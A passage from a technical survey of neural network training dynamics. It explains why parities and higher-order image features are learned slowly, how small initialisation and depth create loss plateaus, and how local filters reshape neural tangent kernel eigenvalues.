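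The proof also works without weight sharing. A locally connected network, which has a separate set of filters at every position, learns the same targets, so the advantage in this problem comes from small patches alone. In an experiment, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz put n handwritten digits in a row and labelled each row by the parity of its three central digits. With filters three digits wide, the CNN and the locally connected network did well for every n they tried, and the locally connected network did better than the CNN. The fully connected network fell to chance at n = 19. When they computed the label from the first, middle and last digits instead, the fully connected network did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did poorly on long rows.

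### Progress behind a flat loss

The product of k pixels out of n, called k-parity, is the standard hard case for gradient descent. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah studied it in 2017 using the fact that different parities are orthogonal. Because of this, a network can correlate with only a few parities at a time, so its gradient is nearly the same whichever parity generates the labels and contains little information about which pixels matter.

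*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* nevertheless reports that several standard architectures learned short parities with ordinary SGD, in roughly n^O(k) steps. The loss stayed flat for most of the run and then dropped suddenly. The paper's analysis suggests that training made steady progress during the flat stretch, rather than searching blindly until it hit on the right pixels. The gradient is small on the relevant weights but even smaller on the irrelevant ones, and this difference, which the paper calls a Fourier gap, builds up over many steps. In the two-pixel product with d = 27, the gradient is 0.077 on each relevant weight and 0.003 on each of the others.

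This progress barely shows in the loss, which depends on a high power of the overlap m. In the setting of Ben Arous and colleagues, a target of pure order k has an average loss proportional to 1 − m^k. If k is 4, a tenfold increase in overlap from 0.02 to 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.16 percent. Even at an overlap of 0.5, the loss has fallen by only 6 percent. To see progress on such a plateau, one has to look at the weights, for example at how far the fastest-moving weight has travelled since the start.

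Barzilai and Shamir likewise attribute the difficulty in their setting to an average loss that is too flat, rather than to spurious local minima. The noise in each gradient exceeds its signal, so the weights move almost like a random walk. They also warn that the hardness of parities doesn't apply to all learning. A computer can quickly find the relevant pixels of a noiseless parity by solving linear equations, and theorists have built a contrived network that learns parities by SGD. Many lower bounds in this field assume that an adversary chooses the gradient noise, which can make SGD look weaker than it is, but Barzilai and Shamir's proof uses SGD's actual noise.

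### How much alignment a random start needs

If learning has to begin from some correlation with the target, we could measure it before training. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) define such a measure in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*. They square the correlation between each untrained neuron's output and the target, then average the result over random starts. The initial alignment is the largest of these averages.

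Their theorem concerns fully connected networks and inputs that are n independent, unbiased values of +1 or −1. If the alignment is smaller than every fixed power of 1/n, then gradient descent with added noise cannot do noticeably better than guessing within a polynomial number of steps. Strictly, the proof covers an extended version of the target, with extra inputs that don't affect the label. It also requires a condition on the nonlinear function used to measure the alignment, which ReLU meets but polynomials don't. A polynomial of degree k has zero alignment with a product of k + 1 pixels, yet gradient descent can learn that product.

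For a product of k pixels, the alignment is about n^(−k). With n = 3,072 and k = 4, this is around 10^(−14). The theorem rules out learning targets whose order keeps growing with the size of the image. It does not rule out learning patterns of fixed order, because their alignment is a fixed power of 1/n. For these patterns, the sample counts above are more informative.

Abbe and colleagues also measured alignment in a setting their theorem doesn't cover, using a small CNN on three pairs of CIFAR classes (cats and dogs, birds and deer, and frogs and trucks). Pairs with very different alignment also had very different accuracy after training. Three pairs are weak evidence, and an easy task could raise both alignment and accuracy. But the result suggests that a CNN's random initial filters already pick up something useful about photographs.

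### Cheaper ways to search

The sample counts of Ben Arous and colleagues apply to SGD that sees each example once and uses a squared loss, but real training runs go through the same images many times. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch twice removes the sample limit set by the information exponent for a broad class of targets, although some symmetric functions remain hard to learn.

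When gradient descent visits an example a second time, the weights have already moved by an amount that depends on its label y. The new gradient therefore contains nonlinear functions of y, such as y² or y³, which may correlate with the input at a lower order than y does. For example, y = z³ − 3z has exponent 3. The correlation E[y z] is zero, but E[y³ z] is 324, so y³ has exponent 1.

The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any such transformation of the label can reach. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. SGD that reuses examples can therefore learn a polynomial target of order 10 from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas one-pass SGD needs d⁹. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes how other loss functions achieve the same result with fresh data,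 and finds that the choice of learning rate can also switch SGD between the two exponents.

This reply is weaker for class labels. If y can only be +1 or −1, every function of y has the form α + βy, so transforming the label leaves its exponent unchanged, and the edge y = x1x2 stays a second-order pattern. With ten classes, a transformed label is a weighted sum of ten yes-or-no labels, and the network already has an output for each. The large savings proved for polynomial targets therefore don't carry over directly to image classification.

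Reuse might still help in other ways. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies a target whose generative exponent is 2, so transforming the labels brings no gain. It finds that training on the whole dataset at every step still needs fewer examples than one-pass SGD, though only by a factor of log d. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks to compute the parity of about half of the input bits, a target with two-valued labels. With a fixed number of training steps, Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) sometimes did better on a small dataset seen repeatedly than on a larger one, while fully connected networks improved steadily with more data. Paren did not test CNNs.

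### Photographs are not independent noise

The theorems above also assume that the inputs, whether Gaussian or coin flips, are independent and have no preferred direction. Photographs differ from these inputs in several ways, most of which make the search easier.

One is that pixels can be bright more often than dark. Let each pixel in a product of four be bright in 75 percent of images, so that its mean is 0.5. The covariance between the label and any one of these pixels is then

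0.5³ − 0.5⁴ · 0.5 = 0.094,

however large the image is. A weighted sum can pick this up at once. By the definition of order used here, the pattern has become first-order, and gradient descent can use this trace to find out which pixels matter. Subtracting the mean from every pixel, a common step before training, leaves the covariance as it is. Paren cites a 2020 proof by Daniely and Malach that networks trained by gradient descent can learn parities when the inputs are suitably uneven. A target can also contain lower-order terms that lead up to the higher ones, as "staircase" targets do.

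Real images can also be much less Gaussian than the theorists' artificial data. The filters in the first layer of a trained CNN resemble those found by independent component analysis (ICA), a method that looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) uses ICA as a model of how these filters arise. On artificial data with one non-Gaussian direction, a popular ICA algorithm needs at least about d⁴ examples. Online SGD needs fewer, and smoothing the loss reduces the number to d². On photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, the ICA algorithm still went through a search phase, but the strong non-Gaussianity of the images made up for its poor scaling with d. This helps explain why the U-Net of Bardone and colleagues began to use higher-order correlations so much sooner than the d³ in their theorem would suggest.

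Finally, photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, and this can change the order of learning. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, propose a simple equation for fully connected two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs with unequal variances. They did not derive it rigorously, but its predictions roughly matched the training times they measured. For a first-order target along a direction with variance γ, the predicted time grows like 1/√γ, apart from a logarithm. For a second-order target along a single direction, it grows like 1/γ. The first-order target is therefore learned first when both lie along the same direction of small variance, but a second-order target can come first if its direction has much more variance. With 100 inputs and the equation's remaining constants set to 1, the predicted time is 111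 units for a second-order target along a direction that holds 10 percent of the total variance, and 149 units for a first-order target along a direction that holds 0.1 percent. By this estimate, a network could learn a second-order pattern in a photograph's coarse light and shade before a first-order pattern in its faint detail.

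## How small initial weights and added depth affect learning time

The estimates of search difficulty mostly concern a single layer of units. In a network with several layers, the gradient on each weight is also multiplied by the other weights on the same path. If those weights start small, the gradient is small too, even for a first-order feature that correlates strongly with the label. Training then begins with a plateau, and more plateaus often follow as the weights move from one saddle point to another.

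### Two small weights in a row

Let a network multiply a feature x by w1 and then by w2, so that its output is w1w2x. The feature has mean zero and variance 1, and its correlation with the label is s. For half the squared error, gradient descent with very small steps gives

dw1/dt = (s − w1w2) w2,  dw2/dt = (s − w1w2) w1.

If both weights are zero, neither moves. But raising both together would lower the loss, so this point is a saddle. Near it, the product w1w2 is negligible, and two equal weights grow like e^(st). They take about ln(1/ε)/s to approach 1 from a starting size of ε. For ε = 0.001, that is 6.9 time units if s = 1 and 13.8 if s = 0.5.

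Suppose the network has a separate pair of weights for each of two uncorrelated features, with s = 1 and s = 0.5. When the stronger feature's weights approach 1, the weaker feature's weights have only reached √0.001, or about 0.032, and their product is 0.001. The output then depends almost entirely on the stronger feature, and the loss stays nearly flat until the weaker feature's weights are large enough to affect the output. If all the weights start at one millionth instead, this plateau lasts twice as long.

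In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) build a general theory of such "saddle-to-saddle" learning. They prove the pattern in this example for the early phase of learning in two-layer linear networks. When the weights along the direction with the strongest correlation, s1, reach order 1, those along all other directions are still of order ε^(1 − s2/s1), where s2 is the next strongest correlation.

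### Recruiting filters one at a time

The theory covers many architectures because its units can be hidden neurons or convolutional filters, whose contributions a layer adds up. Its main claim is that a network starting from small weights behaves at first as if it had one unit, then two, and so on.

Suppose a network with one filter has reached a point where its gradient is zero. A network with two filters can produce the same outputs by using two copies of that filter and splitting the outgoing weight between them, say 30 percent to one and 70 percent to the other, or by keeping the original filter and setting all weights of the other to zero. Either way, the errors on every image are unchanged, so the gradients in the wider network are equal or proportional to gradients that were already zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this for layers of any width and networks of any depth, including convolutional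 ones. The resulting point is usually a saddle in the wider network, because making the extra filter different could lower the loss. This requires further conditions, without which the point could be a local minimum.

They also prove that some relations between filters persist during training. Two filters with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same gradients, so they stay identical. A filter whose weights are all zero stays at zero. With ReLU, two filters whose weights are positive multiples of each other keep that proportion. A layer of 50 filters that are all multiples of one filter therefore continues to act as a layer with one filter. Paths of this kind connect the saddle for one filter to the saddle for two.

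These theorems prove that the saddles and paths exist, but not that training from random weights follows them. To address this, Zhang and colleagues analyse two-layer networks whose units depend linearly or quadratically on their weights, though part of their argument is heuristic. They note that theorists have proved the full sequence of saddles only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights.

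For convolutional networks, the rest of the evidence comes from small simulations. Each "image" was a row of four pixels. Fifty filters, each two pixels wide, read pixels 1 and 2 and then pixels 3 and 4. The output layer had a separate weight for each filter at each of the two positions. The starting weights had a standard deviation of one millionth, and the label was

y = (x1 + x2 − x3 + x4)/√5.

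One filter cannot produce this label, because the first patch needs weights in the ratio 1 : 1 and the second needs them in the ratio −1 : 1. In a network without a nonlinear function, the loss dropped, stayed flat and dropped again. During the plateau, the weights of all 50 filters lay along a single line, so the network could compute only what one filter could. By the end, the filters had spread into two dimensions. A ReLU version trained on four images went through the same stages, as did networks with a fully connected hidden layer after the convolutional one.

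The data determine which filter the network learns first in the linear run. Pixel 3 has twice the variance of the others, and the filter that grows fastest on these data is about (0.96, −0.29). The output layer applies this filter mainly to the second patch, with a negative sign. This gives pixel 3 a large weight with the correct sign and pixel 2 a small weight with the wrong sign.

In both simulations the label was a weighted sum of single pixels, so every stage involved only first-order features. "Simple" here means that few filters suffice, which is another meaning besides the five distinguished earlier. A first-order label can need two filters, and so can the second-order edge x1x2, so learning filter by filter proceeds from low to high order only if the units for low-order features grow first.

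The earlier example, with y = x1x2 and a third pixel x3 that agrees with y in 80 percent of images, shows that this is not automatic. While a ReLU network's output is close to zero, a unit with balanced incoming and outgoing weights grows at the rate E[y ReLU(u·x)], where u is the direction of its incoming weights, scaled to length 1. This rate is 0.30 for a unit that depends only on x3 and slightly higher, 0.35, for a unit already aligned with x1 + x2. But random units start far from both directions, and because the search for the pair takes longer, most of them turn towards x3 while their weights are still small.

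### What shortens or removes the plateaus

The linear networks learn features at different times because the features' correlations differ. If the correlations are equal, the network learns all the features together, in a single drop in the loss. Adding more units hardly changes the timing.

Units that depend on the square of their incoming weights behave differently. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², where a small initial difference grows into a large one. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the larger reaches 1 after 99 time units, when the other is still at 0.083. If both start ten times smaller, the other is at 0.009 when the larger reaches 1. The random start separates the units, and the plateaus remain even when the correlations are equal. Adding units shortens the plateaus, because some unit is likely to start close behind the largest. Zhang and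 colleagues conjecture that ReLU networks resemble the linear case.

They also trained two-layer fully connected networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The loss again fell in two drops, and the plateau between them was longer for pairs that look alike. The correlation that governs this plateau was 3.90 for 0 and 1 but only 1.38 for 3 and 5, so the theory predicts a plateau almost three times as long for the second pair, and the observed lengths roughly agreed. The first drop probably corresponds to the constant solution that Rubruck and colleagues described, since all digit images have much in common. The second probably corresponds to the difference between the class means.

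These runs began with weights around one millionth. As the initial scale increases, the plateaus gradually shorten. At intermediate scales, the simulated networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, but in less pronounced steps. With large random weights, the saddle-to-saddle pattern generally disappears. The nonlinear function also matters. In networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the units start out nearly proportional to one another but do not stay that way, so the theory cannot predict what happens after the first drop.

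The noise in SGD does not seem to disturb the learning sequence much, whereas optimisers designed to avoid saddles do. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer linear network to learn five features of different strengths. Both full gradient descent and SGD learned the features from strongest to weakest, but SGD took longer to learn each one.

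### A chain of equal weights

With more than two layers, the delay grows from a logarithm to a power of the initial scale. Consider a chain of L weights that all have the same value w, so that the output is w^L times the input. The gradient on one weight contains the other L − 1 as factors. While the output is small,

dw/dt = G w^(L−1),

where G is the correlation between the input and the label. Dividing by w^(L−1) and integrating from w0 to 1 gives the time

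- (1 − w0)/G for L = 1,
- ln(1/w0)/G for L = 2,
- (w0^(−(L−2)) − 1)/((L − 2)G) for L ≥ 3.

The table lists these times for G = 1.

| Weights in the chain | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 49.5 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 333 | 333,000 |

Almost all of this time passes before anything visible happens. In the five-weight chain that starts at 0.1, the weights need 292 of the 333 units just to double. Meanwhile the output rises from 0.00001 to 0.0003 of its final size. (The formula leaves out the slowing of growth as the output approaches the target, so it describes the plateau better than the final fit.)

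The shape of the loss near zero explains the jump between two weights and three. There, the part of the loss that training can reduce is proportional to −w^L. For L = 2, the loss curves downwards, so the weights move away from zero exponentially. For L ≥ 3, the curvature at zero vanishes along with the gradient, so the surface is much flatter.

### The number of small layers

Real networks do not consist of single weights, and their layers need not start at the same scale. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extend the chain calculation to fully connected networks with nonlinear functions. The first r layers multiply the signal by a small factor of order ε, and the remaining layers pass it on at roughly full strength. The time to leave the first saddle is then proportional to

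- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3.

Here Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], which lists the correlation of each input with the label. The exponent depends on r, while the total number of layers affects only the constant in front. In a ten-layer network, halving ε doubles the delay if three layers have small initial weights and multiplies it by 256 if all ten do.

The proof has to show that the small layers grow together, as the equal weights in the chain do by assumption. In linear and ReLU networks, very small gradient steps keep the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers exactly constant. With smooth activation functions such as tanh, this difference changes, but Rawal and DeWeese show that the change is negligible close to the saddle. The layers that started at full strength hardly change during the escape from the saddle.

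Γ is a property of the data, so it can be computed before training. Rawal and DeWeese tested the law on networks with handwritten digits or CIFAR10 photographs as inputs. They used one run on the digits to set the unknown constant, and the law then closely predicted the escape times for the photographs and for other initial scales. This also worked when the targets were class labels. They needed a separate constant for each number of small layers, from two to five. The predictions remained accurate under ordinary gradient descent and SGD, although the theorem assumes infinitely small steps.

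The theorem also shows that, during the escape, the network approximately computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that point along E[yx]. For two equally common classes, this is the direction of the difference between the class means, which a single neuron also follows first. This result supports the claim that small smooth networks of any depth learn first-order features first.

But the law applies only if Γ is greater than zero, so that at least one input correlates with the label by itself. For y = x1x2 without the third pixel, Γ is zero and the law gives no escape time. With the third pixel, Γ is 0.6, all of it from x3, so the law describes only how long the network takes to learn x3, not how much longer it takes to learn the pair. Rawal and DeWeese point out that weights in other directions may still be tiny after the first escape, which could cause further delays. Their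 network also has a single output, no convolutional layers and a smooth nonlinear function, whereas CNNs commonly use ReLU.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) covers ReLU networks, which a theory that assumes smoothness leaves out. Near zero, multiplying all weights of an L-layer ReLU network by a factor c multiplies its output by c^L. The weights therefore settle into a fixed direction while they are still small, then grow along it following the same kind of power law as the chain.

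Several such escape directions can exist. Bantzis and colleagues prove that in the fastest one, the deeper layers are close to rank one, so each passes on little more than one number per image. The first few layers can have higher rank. The bound on how far a layer can be from rank one tightens slowly, with the fourth root of the layer's position, and includes a constant that depends on the data. If the ratio that determines this constant is 2, the bound does not constrain the first 449 layers. In their experiment, the effect appeared at a much shallower depth. After the first drop in the loss, one direction dominated every layer of a six-layer fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second direction emerged later in training.

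Low rank does not imply low order. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly around a circle and gave neighbours opposite labels. The two classes have the same mean and covariance, so Γ is zero. A three-layer ReLU network can still leave the saddle. Its fastest known escape uses two directions in the first layer and has a speed of 0.5, compared with 0.414 for the best escape in which every layer has rank one. Wide networks usually found the faster escape. With only two inputs, a randomly initialized network easily finds a higher-order pattern, so small weights by themselves do not force the network to learn class means first.

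### A general delay does not set the order

The chain formula contains the correlation G only as a divisor, so a feature with G = 0.25 takes four times as long to learn as one with G = 1 in a chain of any length. With two weights starting at 0.1, the times are 2.3 for the stronger feature and 9.2 for the weaker one. With five weights, they are 333 and 1,332. Depth increases the gap in training steps but not the ratio. The escape law likewise describes a delay that applies to every feature passing through the small layers, so a further argument is needed to show that depth holds back abstractions in particular.

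Smooth activation functions explain a small part of why second-order features take longer to learn than first-order ones. Near zero, such a function has the form σ(u) = u + au² + …, and a second-order feature has to use the squared term, which adds another factor of the first weight. Apart from constants, a second-order feature in a chain of L weights therefore takes as long to learn as a first-order feature in a chain of L + 1. For chains of two to five weights starting at 0.1, the second-order times are 9, 49.5, 333 and 2,500, which are 3.9, 5.5, 6.7 and 7.5 times the first-order times. This ratio approaches but never exceeds 10 as depth increases, so most of the relative delay is already present in a shallow network. The argument does not apply to ReLU, which has no squared term at zero.

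There are two more specific proposals for why depth might delay abstractions. One is that upper layers depend on lower ones, and the other is that short and long paths through the network compete.

### Upper layers depend on lower ones

A filter that detects wheels has to combine arcs found by filters in earlier layers. While those earlier filters are still random, the wheel filter receives arbitrary mixtures of pixels, and a gradient step that improves it for these mixtures may be useless once the earlier filters change. A blue tint is easier to detect, because the output of almost any random filter shifts when its whole patch turns bluer. Dependence on earlier filters would therefore delay abstractions more than first-order features.

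*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes a matching observation, that the layers of deep networks converge from the bottom up, and credits it to Raghu and colleagues (2017) and two later studies. It also lists conflicting explanations. The loss may be smoother with respect to the lower layers, so they reach good weights quickly, or the gradient reaching them may vanish as the loss falls, so they stop before their weights are good. Only the first explanation fits the idea that upper layers build on finished lower ones.

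The way researchers measure convergence can also bias results towards finding that lower layers converge first. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer's outputs during training with its outputs at the end. A layer's outputs depend on every layer below it, so they are unlikely to stabilise while those layers are still changing. An upper layer might therefore acquire useful weights early and still appear to converge late.

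Upper layers do not always need trained filters beneath them. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved this for a network with a very large number of random filters.

Learning a low-order feature first can shorten the time needed to learn an abstraction. Suppose an abstraction depends on a chain of four weights that start at 0.1, and the first two also serve an edge feature that helps with classification by itself. Once learning the edge feature has raised those two weights to 1, the abstraction needs another 2.3 time units, compared with 49.5 when all four weights start at 0.1. This speedup depends on the low-order feature and the abstraction using the same filters.

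### Short paths learn first

The other proposal is that features that need few layers train faster and leave less for the deeper parts of the network to learn. For example, a skip connection carries a layer's input around one or more layers and adds it to their output, so the signal can take a short path or a long one.

Suppose a short path with two weights and a long path with four can both carry the same feature, with G = 1 and all weights starting at 0.1. The short path learns the feature in 2.3 time units, while the weights on the long path grow only from 0.100 to 0.102. The long path then has almost no gradient left because the short path has already removed the error.

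Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer fully connected networks with small initial weights and found that a skip connection around one layer made training faster, and one around two layers made it faster still. The weights in the skipped layers could stay near zero while the rest of the network learned, so the network behaved like a shallower one. This held for both linear and ReLU networks.

In that experiment, however, the short path could learn everything the task required. If the long path carries a feature that the short one cannot compute, some error remains and continues to train the long path. For example, if the short path has learned the best rule based on x3, it outputs 0.6x3. The remaining error is y − 0.6x3, and its correlation with x1x2 is 1 − 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.64. The short path has weakened the gradient towards the pair by 36 percent but has not removed it.

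In a residual network, each block of layers has a skip connection, so a signal can pass through the block or go around it. A network with n blocks therefore has 2^n paths. A 110-layer network has 54 blocks, and its average path passes through 27 of them. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie found that most of the gradient came from paths through only 5 to 17 blocks, which make up less than half a percent of all paths.

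If each block multiplies the gradient by a factor g, the total gradient through paths of k blocks is proportional to the number of such paths times g^k. With g at about a quarter, this total peaks near 11 blocks. Beyond that, the gradient per path shrinks faster than the number of paths grows.

This shows that short paths dominate the gradient, but they are short only relative to the whole network. Each block has two convolutional layers, so the dominant paths contain 10 to 34 convolutional layers. Ten layers of three-by-three filters span at least 21 pixels of a 32-pixel image, enough to combine edges into parts of objects. Veit and colleagues did not measure which features the paths carried or when the network learned them. Their result is compatible with a race between paths but does not show that the race favours low-order features.

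### Initialisation, normalisation and skip connections

Much of the delay in these calculations comes from layers that shrink the signal, which standard practice avoids. Kaiming initialisation, a common method for ReLU networks, draws the weights of a unit with n inputs from a distribution with variance 2/n. Summing the n weighted inputs gives a variance of twice the inputs' mean square. ReLU then halves the mean square, so the signal keeps its size from layer to layer.

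For a three-by-three filter that reads 64 channels (the outputs of 64 filters in the layer below), n is 576 and a typical weight is 0.06. Although each weight is small, the layer as a whole is not small in the sense used by the escape law, where ε refers to how much a layer shrinks the signal. A network with standard initialisation therefore need not have any small layers, and the long delays in the chain table do not carry over to it.

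Small deviations still compound across layers. If each layer shrinks the signal by 10 percent, 12 percent remains after 20 layers and 0.3 percent after 56. Batch normalisation corrects this during training by subtracting each filter's average output over the batch and dividing by the standard deviation, which resets the scale at every layer.

Even with careful initialisation and batch normalisation, added depth made CNNs harder to train. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues used both methods to train networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR10. The 56-layer network had higher error on both the training and test images. Overfitting cannot explain the higher training error, and neither can a lack of capacity, because the deeper network could match the shallower one if its extra layers passed their input on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find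 such a solution within the training time. The researchers thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause because batch normalisation kept the signals from becoming too small.

Skip connections reversed the result. With them, the test error was 8.75 percent for 20 layers and 6.97 percent for 56. In the chain, a skip connection around each weight replaces the factor w with 1 + w, and the growth equation becomes

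dw/dt = G(1 + w)^(L−1).

With skip connections, the other factors start near 1 rather than near zero. For five weights and G = 1, growth from 0.1 to 1 takes 0.21 time units, compared with 333 in the plain chain. The comparison of 20 and 56 layers is therefore evidence about plain networks of its time, and modern CNNs with skip connections don't show the same penalty for added depth.

The way layers are connected can affect learning speed even when the initial weights are scaled correctly. *Deep Architecture Connectivity Matters for Its Convergence* (2022) compares three ways of connecting the same kind of fully connected layers, all with Kaiming initialisation. On handwritten digits and CIFAR10, the three networks learned at different speeds, in the order the paper's theory predicted. On CIFAR10, the network that was slowest at first reached a slightly higher final accuracy than one of the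 others.

Some theoretical guarantees also suggest that networks with more layers converge more slowly, including one derived in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026). But these guarantees only set an upper limit on training time, and actual training may be much faster. The paper leaves open the possibility that a tighter analysis of standard networks could remove the dependence on depth.

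### When depth speeds learning up

The chain equation can also favour the deeper network. Let p be the product of L equal weights, and compare it with a single weight that computes the same function at the same learning rate. When the single weight grows at rate g, the product grows at rate

L p^(2 − 2/L) g.

For five weights and p = 0.01, the product grows about 300 times more slowly than the single weight. The two grow equally fast at p = 0.37, and near p = 1 the product grows five times faster. Whether a deep chain takes more or less time overall than a single weight therefore depends on the starting value of p.

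Arora, Cohen and Hazan studied this effect in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018), which Rawal and DeWeese cite as evidence that depth can accelerate optimisation. They replaced a linear model with a product of several linear layers. The extra layers cannot compute anything new, so any change in training speed is not due to the model being able to perform tasks that need depth. In the product, gradient descent takes larger steps along directions in which the weights have already moved, somewhat like an optimiser with momentum. On some regression problems, the product trained faster than the single layer.

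For nonlinear networks, Xu and Zhou proposed an explanation in *Deep Frequency Principle Towards Understanding Why Deeper Learning Is Faster* (2021). They split a network at a hidden layer and treated the lower part as preparation for the upper part, which has to learn a function from the hidden layer's outputs to the labels. In their experiments, this function varied more slowly when the split was higher, and the effect developed during training. Networks tend to fit slowly varying functions first, so adding lower layers would make the upper layers' task easier.

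This reverses the argument from dependence. Upper layers still rely on lower ones, but the lower layers simplify the problem as they learn. An abstraction that varies rapidly with the pixels can vary slowly with the features beneath it. Xu and Zhou measured frequency rather than statistical order, so their experiments do not show that deeper networks learn higher-order features earlier, but they are evidence against the assumption that each added layer must delay learning those features.

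## How local filters and shared weights rank patterns

The effect of an added layer also depends on which units it connects. According to the architectural explanation, a network's connections make some functions faster to learn than others, even before training uses any labels. The theory is most precise for very wide networks, in which every weight stays close to its starting value.

### The neural tangent kernel

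Let f(x) be the network's output for image x, and let r(x) = f(x) − y be its error. If the loss is half the average squared error, gradient descent with very small steps moves each weight θ at the rate

dθ/dt = −η E[r(x′) ∂f(x′)/∂θ],

where the average runs over the training images x′. Each movement also changes the output for x. Adding up these changes over all the weights gives

dr(x)/dt = −η E[K(x, x′) r(x′)], with K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ.

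The kernel K measures how much a correction to the output for x′ shifts the output for x. Normally K changes as the weights change. Xiao (2021), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, credits Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) with showing that in a sufficiently wide network, with suitable scaling, K hardly changes during training and is practically the same for every random initialization. This fixed K is called the neural tangent kernel.

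An eigenfunction of K is a function φ for which E[K(x, x′) φ(x′)] = λφ(x), where λ is its eigenvalue. If the error is cφ, the equation above becomes dc/dt = −ηλc, so c shrinks as exp(−ηλt). A general error is a sum of eigenfunctions, and each part shrinks independently at its own rate. With η = 1, the parts with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.001 fall to 1 percent of their initial size after 4.6, 46 and 4,605 time units.

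For example, a model that outputs a weighted sum of pixels has the kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′. If each pixel is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, each single pixel is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. The product x1x2 is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of pixels and has eigenvalue 0.

The labels determine how much of each eigenfunction the network has to learn, but not how fast it learns each one. Unlike training that starts near a saddle point, this training has no plateau, because every part of the error with a positive eigenvalue starts to shrink at once.

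### Spectral bias and two kinds of frequency

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer fully connected ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, a tendency they call spectral bias. A fixed kernel would behave the same way, because the fraction of each wave left to learn after time t is exp(−ηλt) whatever its amplitude, where η is the learning rate and λ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that wave.

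For shallow, very wide networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) gives a learning time proportional to k² for a function of frequency k. A wave of frequency 50 would take 100 times as long to learn as one of frequency 5.

Spectral bias concerns response frequency, not spatial frequency. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured it in CNNs trained on CIFAR10. They softened each label by an amount that rose and fell like a wave with the length of the image's pixel vector, which does not depend on where the pixels are. The CNNs fitted slow waves almost immediately but had not fitted the fastest ones after 250 passes through the data.

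The bias differed across the space of images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also blended pairs of images in varying proportions and tracked how the network's predictions changed with the blend. As training went on, the predictions varied faster between images of different classes but more slowly between images of the same class.

Spatial frequency has an ordering of its own. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, analysed a linear CNN with one hidden layer. If v is the variance of image patches along some pattern, the strength of the filters' response to that pattern after t steps is roughly proportional to

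(1 − (1 − ηv)^t)/√v.

Early in training, the network responds ten times more strongly to a coarse pattern with v = 1 than to a fine one with v = 0.01. After very many steps, that ratio is reversed. Photographs vary most along coarse patterns, so the network learns low spatial frequencies first. But it computes only a weighted sum of pixels throughout training, so all of these features are first-order.

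### How locality changes the eigenvalues

For images scaled to the same length, the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the overlap t = x·x′/d, where d is the number of pixels, and can be written as a power series in t. When the pixels are independent and each is +1 or −1, a product of r pixels first appears in the t^r term, which contains a factor of 1/d^r. The product's eigenvalue is therefore 1/d^r, up to a constant factor. Every pair of pixels has the same eigenvalue, whether the two are neighbours or at opposite ends of the image.

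Now let the first layer have filters that cover separate patches of p pixels, so that there are d/p patches. The kernel first compares the two images patch by patch, with overlaps that contain a factor 1/p instead of 1/d, and then averages over the patches. A product of r pixels in one patch has an eigenvalue of about

(p/d) · 1/p^r = 1/(d p^(r−1)).

If the output layer only adds up the patch outputs, a product of pixels from different patches has eigenvalue 0. With a second nonlinear layer that spans all the patches, the product of two pixels from different patches has eigenvalue (p/d)² · 1/p² = 1/d², the same as in the fully connected network.

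In an image of 256 pixels with 16 patches of 16 pixels, a pair of pixels within one patch has an eigenvalue of 1/4,096, compared with 1/65,536 for a pair in different patches. A product of three pixels in one patch also has an eigenvalue of 1/65,536, so the network should learn it about as fast as the pair in different patches. The eigenvalue depends on both the order of the interaction and the distance between the pixels. Small patches help here for much the same reason they reduce the number of images needed to find a pattern from a random start.

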